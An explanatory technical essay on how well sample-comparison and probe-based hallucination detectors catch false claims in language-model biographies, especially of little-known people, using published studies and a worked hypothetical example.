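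SelfCheckGPT's entailment scorer scored only 0.04 below the trained probes on TriviaQA, but 0.10 to 0.13 below them on TruthfulQA. We would expect this pattern if models repeat popular misconceptions in every sample but their hidden states still contain some trace of the error. However, Li and colleagues did not separate repeated errors from varying ones, so the scores support this explanation only indirectly.

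TruthfulQA also gives imprecise results. For Llama 3.2 3B, the 95% confidence intervals extended about 0.07 to 0.09 on either side of the scores, and the intervals for SAPLMA and the entailment scorer overlapped. But SAPLMA scored higher than the entailment scorer on all five models, so the difference is less likely to be due to chance.

The benchmark may overstate how well sampling detects repeated errors. Li and colleagues used the test data to decide whether a high or low score from each detector should count as suspicious, and none of their published AUROC scores is below 0.5. A detector that rated false answers as safer than true ones could therefore have its scores reversed and appear better than chance. A user with no labelled answers would not know to reverse the scores.

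The probes' advantage also depends on having enough labels. Li and colleagues timed the methods on Llama 3.2 3B, using up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. In that small run, SAPLMA averaged 0.58 and the entailment scorer 0.77, but on the full datasets SAPLMA averaged 0.72 and the entailment scorer 0.69. Once labels were available, SAPLMA was much faster, taking about 5 seconds per 100 examples compared with 441 for the entailment scorer, which needed five extra answers to each question.

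### Checking against an outside text

An outside text can contradict a falsehood even if the model repeats it in every sample. Manakul and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 biographies by replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article. The table gives the correlation with human scores for whole passages.

| Scorer | 20 samples | Wikipedia opening |
|---|---|---|
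| Prompted model | 78.32 | 85.90 |
| Entailment classifier | 74.14 | 78.84 |
| BERTScore | 58.18 | 58.71 |
| Question answering | 61.07 | 57.26 |
| Unigram, rarest token | 64.71 | 28.67 |

The two scorers that judge whether a text supports a sentence did better. But the unigram scorer did much worse, because it relies on word counts and one paragraph contains too few words.

The improvement was larger on the harder task of finding majorly inaccurate sentences, where the prompted scorer's AUC-PR rose from 53.19 to 65.26. That is a substantial gain from a single paragraph, which would often omit details such as where someone earned a doctorate. A longer article should help check such details, but the experiment didn't test one.

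Using a reference text can also save computation. The prompted scorer needs one comparison per sentence instead of 20, and the model doesn't have to write any samples. With ChatGPT as the judge, the cost of checking all the passages would fall from about $20 to $1.

The main difficulty is finding a suitable text. Manakul and colleagues began with people whose Wikipedia articles they already had. A practical system has to search for a source, make sure it describes the right Marta Lindholm, and judge whether it is reliable. If the source is the page from which the model learned the false claim about Uppsala, the check will confirm that claim.

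Manakul and colleagues also point out that no database can cover every use of a language model. When no reliable text about a person exists, as is common for obscure subjects, only the less conclusive checks are available. When reliable text does exist, an editor should also look up claims that stay the same across samples, because checking only those that vary would leave every repeated falsehood in place. The most damaging claims, such as accusations of a crime, need checking even if all the samples agree.

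## What happens when the subject is little known

Researchers have mostly tested these detectors on people with Wikipedia articles, often long ones. Marta Lindholm, a botanist who studied the mosses of one Baltic island, might have a few lines there or none. A model asked for her biography has learned few facts about her, so how useful it is to compare samples depends on what the model writes instead.

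### Five possible outcomes

Lindholm was born in Kalmar, took her doctorate at Lund, catalogued the mosses of Öland and died in 1981. Suppose a better-known chemist has the same name. The table shows five things a model might do, with ten samples for each.

| Outcome | What the samples contain | Detector's result |
|---|---|---|
| Varied invention | Ten different years of death | Flags the year, correctly |
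| Refusal | Six biographies and four replies that decline to write one | Depends on how it counts refusals |
| Stable default guess | A doctorate from Uppsala in all ten | Passes it, wrongly |
| Merging with a namesake | The chemist's medal in nine of the ten | Passes it, wrongly |
| True but seldom mentioned | The catalogue of mosses in two of the ten | Flags it, wrongly |

Detectors were designed to catch invented details that vary between samples, and a model should produce more of these when it has learned less about the subject. Farquhar and colleagues describe the errors that semantic entropy finds as caused by a lack of knowledge. But a lack of knowledge can also lead a model to repeat a default guess across samples, such as Uppsala for a Swedish botanist.

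Some indirect evidence suggests that models fall back on generic statements. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) had three language models write about rivers, natural disasters and car models, then counted the different words in the combined texts. Texts about obscure rivers and disasters used a smaller vocabulary than texts about famous ones, but for cars there was almost no difference. Generic statements would produce this pattern, but so would small rivers having less to describe. The researchers also didn't draw repeated samples, so the experiment can't show whether the statements were stable.

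True details that few samples mention may be a bigger problem when the subject is obscure. Every biography of a famous scientist is likely to mention their main discovery. Lindholm's life has no comparable event, so most of the true claims about her could be minor details that a short biography might leave out.

### Refusals

A model that declines to write about Lindholm avoids inventing a life for her, but models differ greatly in how often they decline. A useful measure is the guessing rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer.

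Training can greatly change the guessing rate. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The model declined 81% of them and got 15% wrong, which is a guessing rate of 16%. They then trained copies of the model with methods meant to make it more factual. One method, FactGRPO, which rewards supported claims in long answers, raised the guessing rate to 56%. Another, FAITH, raised it to 100% because the model no longer declined any questions.

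A model that declines hard questions may still make unsupported claims in a biography. The original Llama model also wrote biographies for the study, averaging nearly 28 claims each, and a web search supported only 12 of them. The two tests covered different subjects, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, a biography gives a model many chances to guess and no obvious point at which to stop.

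A model can also leave out one fact and write the rest. Braslavski and colleagues compared the river lengths in the models' texts with those in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. For obscure rivers, they could compare 507 lengths from the small model Qwen 2.5 7B but only 420 from GPT-5, so GPT-5 apparently omitted at least 87 lengths that it could have guessed. GPT-5's average error was 17% of the true length, compared with 80% for Qwen. Such omissions help the reader, but if one sample omits a fact that another includes, a detector may treat the fact as unsupported.

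Refusals are also hard to score. Suppose the main response correctly gives Lund as the place of Lindholm's doctorate, six samples agree, and four are refusals. A judge that checks whether each sample supports the claim will count the four refusals as unsupportive, giving a suspicion score of 0.4. A detector that discards refusals will give a score of 0. Neither score seems quite right, because the refusals are evidence that the model is unsure about Lindholm in general, not about Lund in particular. A better report would give the number of refusals separately and score the claims on the remaining biographies.

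FActScore's procedure and the tests of IUQ leave this problem out by discarding refusals, so their results probably favour better-known people.

### Two people with one name

For *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia. They gave language models five short Wikipedia passages retrieved for each name and asked for a biography. In one case, Llama 2 13B gave Dick Hanley the birth year of a swimmer (1936) and the death year of a figure in American football (1970). Wikipedia supports each claim in the biography for at least one Dick Hanley, so its FActScore was 100%.

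Their corrected score, D-FActScore, checks whether the claims fit together. It groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia article that best matches the group, and checks the whole group against that article alone. Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would distinguish | People whose facts appear |
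|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote about the namesakes separately. Llama often combined facts about two people in what looked like one biography, and its score fell by 16 points when all the claims had to fit the same person. Both models date from 2023 and worked from passages that the researchers supplied, so the results show that models mix up facts about different people, but not how often a current model does so from memory.

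If a model merges the two Lindholms in the same way every time, comparing samples won't reveal the error. If some samples describe one Lindholm and some describe the other, the detector can flag accurate claims and pass false ones. Suppose four of ten samples describe the botanist, who is the intended subject, and six describe the chemist. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 will flag most of an accurate main response about the botanist, because six samples conflict with nearly every claim. It will pass a main response about the chemist, who is the wrong woman, because only four samples conflict with it.

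Such a split is plausible. When the passages covered several namesakes but the model wrote about only one, it chose the person with the most Wikipedia page views in 45% to 55% of cases. A model that writes from memory may favour the better-known person more strongly, because it has seen more text about that person.

A user can reduce the confusion by asking for "Marta Lindholm, the Swedish botanist". The samples then provide no evidence about her nationality or profession, since the prompt supplied both, but they should at least describe the same person. Sorting the samples by person before comparing claims would also help. Shared names become more common as subjects become more obscure, at least for the rivers, disasters and cars that Braslavski and colleagues studied. For example, English Wikipedia includes eight rivers named Colorado River.

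### Who the test sets leave out

The best-known test sets contain few people like Lindholm. SelfCheckGPT took its subjects from the longest fifth of the Wikipedia articles in its source. FactualBio includes less prominent people, but they all had Wikipedia pages too, so neither set covers people without one.

Researchers need some text to check the claims against, and this can be hard to find for little-known subjects. Braslavski and colleagues had this problem with rivers. Wikidata lists 426,449 of them, but only 40,914 have an English Wikipedia page. Removing the pages that Wikipedia's editors mark as incomplete left 17,783, about 4% of the original list, and they then dropped any page with fewer than 200 characters. They acknowledge that this favours more popular subjects.

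The gap matters more for people because a person without a page can still be harmed by a false biography. ChatGPT falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had no public profile, as a murderer. Researchers could test such cases by asking private individuals to check biographies of themselves, as Schrier did with a single biography from GPT-4o. These people would know whether a birthplace or former employer was right even if no published source mentioned it.

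### How accuracy falls with popularity

Early work on checking biographies already took popularity into account. In 2023, Min and colleagues chose FActScore's 183 people to cover different levels of popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views and by how often each person appeared in a large collection of text. Braslavski and colleagues also covered different levels of popularity in a larger set of 3,000 rivers, disasters and cars. They sorted each type of subject by page views in 2024 and divided it into three groups, each with a third of the total views. The table shows the share of GPT-5's claims that the subject's Wikipedia page supported.

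| Subject | Well known | Middle | Little known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| Disasters | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Cars | 77% | 72% | 63% |

The much smaller Llama 3 8B did worse and fell further in relative terms, from 58% to 25% on rivers. The models also wrote nearly as much about obscure subjects as about famous ones. GPT-5 made about 30 claims about each famous river and 27 about each obscure one. If a model writes about obscure people in the same way, it will fill much of the biography with claims it has little basis for.

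However, these figures depend on which evidence the checker uses. When the researchers added Wikipedia search results to that evidence, GPT-5's gap between famous and obscure rivers shrank from 24 points to 13, mostly because the score for famous rivers fell by eight points. The score for obscure rivers rose by three. A famous river's main page was probably sufficient, and the extra passages may have misled the checker. Obscure subjects scored lower with either kind of evidence, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

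### When a "false" claim is true

Amatya and colleagues checked claims from biographies both by web search and against the person's Wikipedia article. The article passages supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web search supported. An automatic check against Wikipedia would therefore label many claims as unsupported even though evidence for them exists elsewhere, and this should happen more often when the article is short.

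Web search doesn't remove the problem. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims that the automatic checker had judged by web search. Where they agreed, the checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

A checker can also report contradictions that don't exist. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people from the FActScore list. Claude Sonnet 5 compared the 100 claims with the people's Wikipedia articles and labelled 20 as contradicted. The researchers checked those 20 by hand and found that 15 were either supported or impossible to decide from the article, which reduced the share of contradicted claims from 20% to 5%. They did not check the claims labelled as supported by hand, so some of those labels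 may also be wrong.

Wrong labels can make a detector look either worse or better than it is. Suppose 28 of 100 claims are labeled "false" but 10 of those 28 are true, an error rate close to the one in Amatya and colleagues' audit. Suppose also that the detector ranks an ordinary true claim below a real falsehood 90% of the time.

If the 10 mislabelled claims are well-known facts, samples will repeat them as often as other true claims. The detector then ranks them correctly, but this counts as an error because they are labelled false, so its measured AUROC is 0.76 when its real AUROC is 0.90. If the 10 are minor details, such as Lindholm's catalogue of mosses, samples will repeat them as rarely as inventions. The detector then wrongly flags them, but this counts as correct, so its measured AUROC is 0.90 when its real AUROC is 0.85.

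The second case seems more likely for obscure people, whose Wikipedia articles are often short. A test could then miss some of a detector's worst mistakes. Checking by hand every claim labelled "false" would catch this, and is not much work on a small test set.

### Whether detection gets harder

*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published comparison by popularity, with an AUROC of 0.953 for well-known people and 0.937 for little-known people. The small gap is weak evidence that obscurity hardly matters when comparing samples, because SPANUQ doesn't compare samples when it runs and these scores don't measure how well it finds false claims.

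SPANUQ is a trained probe. It reads the hidden states of a language model, marks the stretches of text that make separate claims, and predicts an uncertainty score for each. To create its training target, the researchers had Qwen3-14B write a main response and 20 samples for each prompt. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether each sample supported, contradicted or did not mention each claim. The target is

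Uncertainty = contradicting samples / (contradicting samples + supporting samples)

Suppose the main response says Lindholm died in 1974. One sample agrees, eight give other years and eleven don't mention her death. The target is 8/9, or 0.89. If all 20 samples repeat a false claim that she had a doctorate from Uppsala, the target for that claim is 0, and the probe counts as correct if it gives the claim a low score. The researchers drop any claim that none of the samples mentions.

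The AUROC therefore measures how well the probe predicts disagreement between samples. The probe does this almost as well for less popular people as for more popular ones, which could save a user from having to draw samples. But the AUROC doesn't show that disagreement is equally good evidence of falsehood for both groups.

The "little-known" group includes anyone whose Wikipedia page has fewer than 10,000 views a month, so many of them may not be very obscure. The test covered only 64 such people. The researchers balanced the test set so that high- and low-uncertainty claims were equally represented in each subject area, and average uncertainty was about 0.3 in every popularity group. In the unbalanced training data, average uncertainty was 0.48 for little-known people and 0.16 for well-known ones, so samples disagreed far more often about less popular people, as the theory behind resampling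 predicts.

Zhang and colleagues separately tested whether disagreement between samples indicates that a claim is false. Five annotators checked 2,000 claims from several subject areas and had to cite an outside source for each verdict. When fewer than a fifth of the samples that addressed a claim contradicted it, 5.8% of the claims were false. When at least four fifths did, 87.6% were false. A threshold of one half would have caught about 61% of the false claims and flagged about 4% of the true ones. The study doesn't break these human judgements down by popularity.

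It also doesn't break down results by popularity for SelfCheckGPT or the other sampling detectors it ran, and there seems to be no other study that directly tests how popularity affects such detectors. Bouchard and colleagues' biographies of 500 people might make such a test possible if someone grouped the people by page views, rechecked the labels for the least popular and calculated a separate AUROC for each group.

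The effect of obscurity is hard to predict. It makes false details vary more between samples, which helps the detector, but it also makes true details vary more, which hurts it. Suppose that for a famous person, a typical true claim has a 95% chance of appearing in a sample and a typical false one has a 50% chance. For Lindholm, the chances might be 60% and 15%. With one sample per claim, the chance of ranking a true and a false claim correctly depends only on the gap between the two probabilities. The gap is 45 points in both cases, so the detector would do equally well. If the model had a default guess that it repeated across samples, the 15% would rise and Lindholm would be the harder subject.

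### The same detector leaves more errors behind

An unflagged claim about an obscure person is less trustworthy than one about a well-known person, even if the detector works equally well on both, because more of the claims are false to begin with. Suppose a detector catches 70% of false claims and also flags 20% of true ones. If 10 of 100 claims about a well-known person are false, 75 claims go unflagged, and 3 of those (4%) are false. If 50 of 100 claims about an obscure person are false, 55 go unflagged, and 15 of those (27%) are false.

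| | Well-known person | Obscure person |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 7 of 10 | 35 of 50 |
| True claims flagged | 18 of 90 | 10 of 50 |
| Claims left unflagged | 75 | 55 |
| False claims among them | 3 (4%) | 15 (27%) |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns, but more than a quarter of the claims it passes about the obscure person are false. To reduce that share to 4% without flagging more true claims, it would have to catch about 97% of the false ones. Half of the claims about an obscure person could plausibly be false, since half of GPT-5's claims about obscure rivers had no support in Wikipedia.

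Flags, however, are more reliable when the subject is obscure. Of the flagged claims, 35 of the 45 about the obscure person are false, compared with 7 of the 25 about the well-known one. An editor of Lindholm's biography would have good reason to delete a flagged claim that no source confirms, but little reason to trust an unflagged one.

### Adjusting scores for groups of people

One response is to convert each score into a probability that depends on how well known the person is. If eight of ten samples support a claim, it might have a 95% chance of being true for a famous person but a 65% chance for a little-known one such as Lindholm. Calibrating on both kinds of people together would give a figure too low for the famous person and too high for Lindholm.

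Terrance Liu and Steven Wu measured this kind of error in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*. They had two small models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, write biographies of 8,541 people drawn from a collection of real Google searches. They scored each claim by the share of further samples that contained it. They then divided the people into 77 overlapping groups by Wikidata attributes, such as sex, and by pairs of attributes.

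The first method tested was Platt scaling, a standard method that uses labelled examples to fit a curve from scores to probabilities. Error is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct claims, and its square root gives a rough gap in percentage points. For Llama, Platt scaling reduced this gap from about 57 points to 1.5 over the whole dataset, but the gap was still about 24 points in the worst group.

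They then added a separate adjustment for each group:

Log-odds that the claim is true = a + b × support + the adjustments for the person's groups

This cut the gap in the worst group to about 8 points and slightly improved the overall figure. Mistral's results were similar. Small groups give noisy estimates, so chance probably accounts for part of the worst-group error, but the same noise affected both methods.

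A detector could group subjects by ranges of page views in the same way. The adjustment would lower the probability of every claim in Lindholm's biography, so readers would know to be more careful. It would not change the order of the claims, because they would all move together on the log-odds scale. Her false doctorate from Uppsala, which every sample repeats, would still rank above her true birthplace, which most samples get wrong.

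The method also requires labelled claims about people in each group. A developer can't use page views to choose a group for someone without a page, and the test sets described above contain no labelled biographies of such people. The developer could apply the adjustment for the least popular people who have pages, but it would probably still overstate the reliability of claims about Lindholm.
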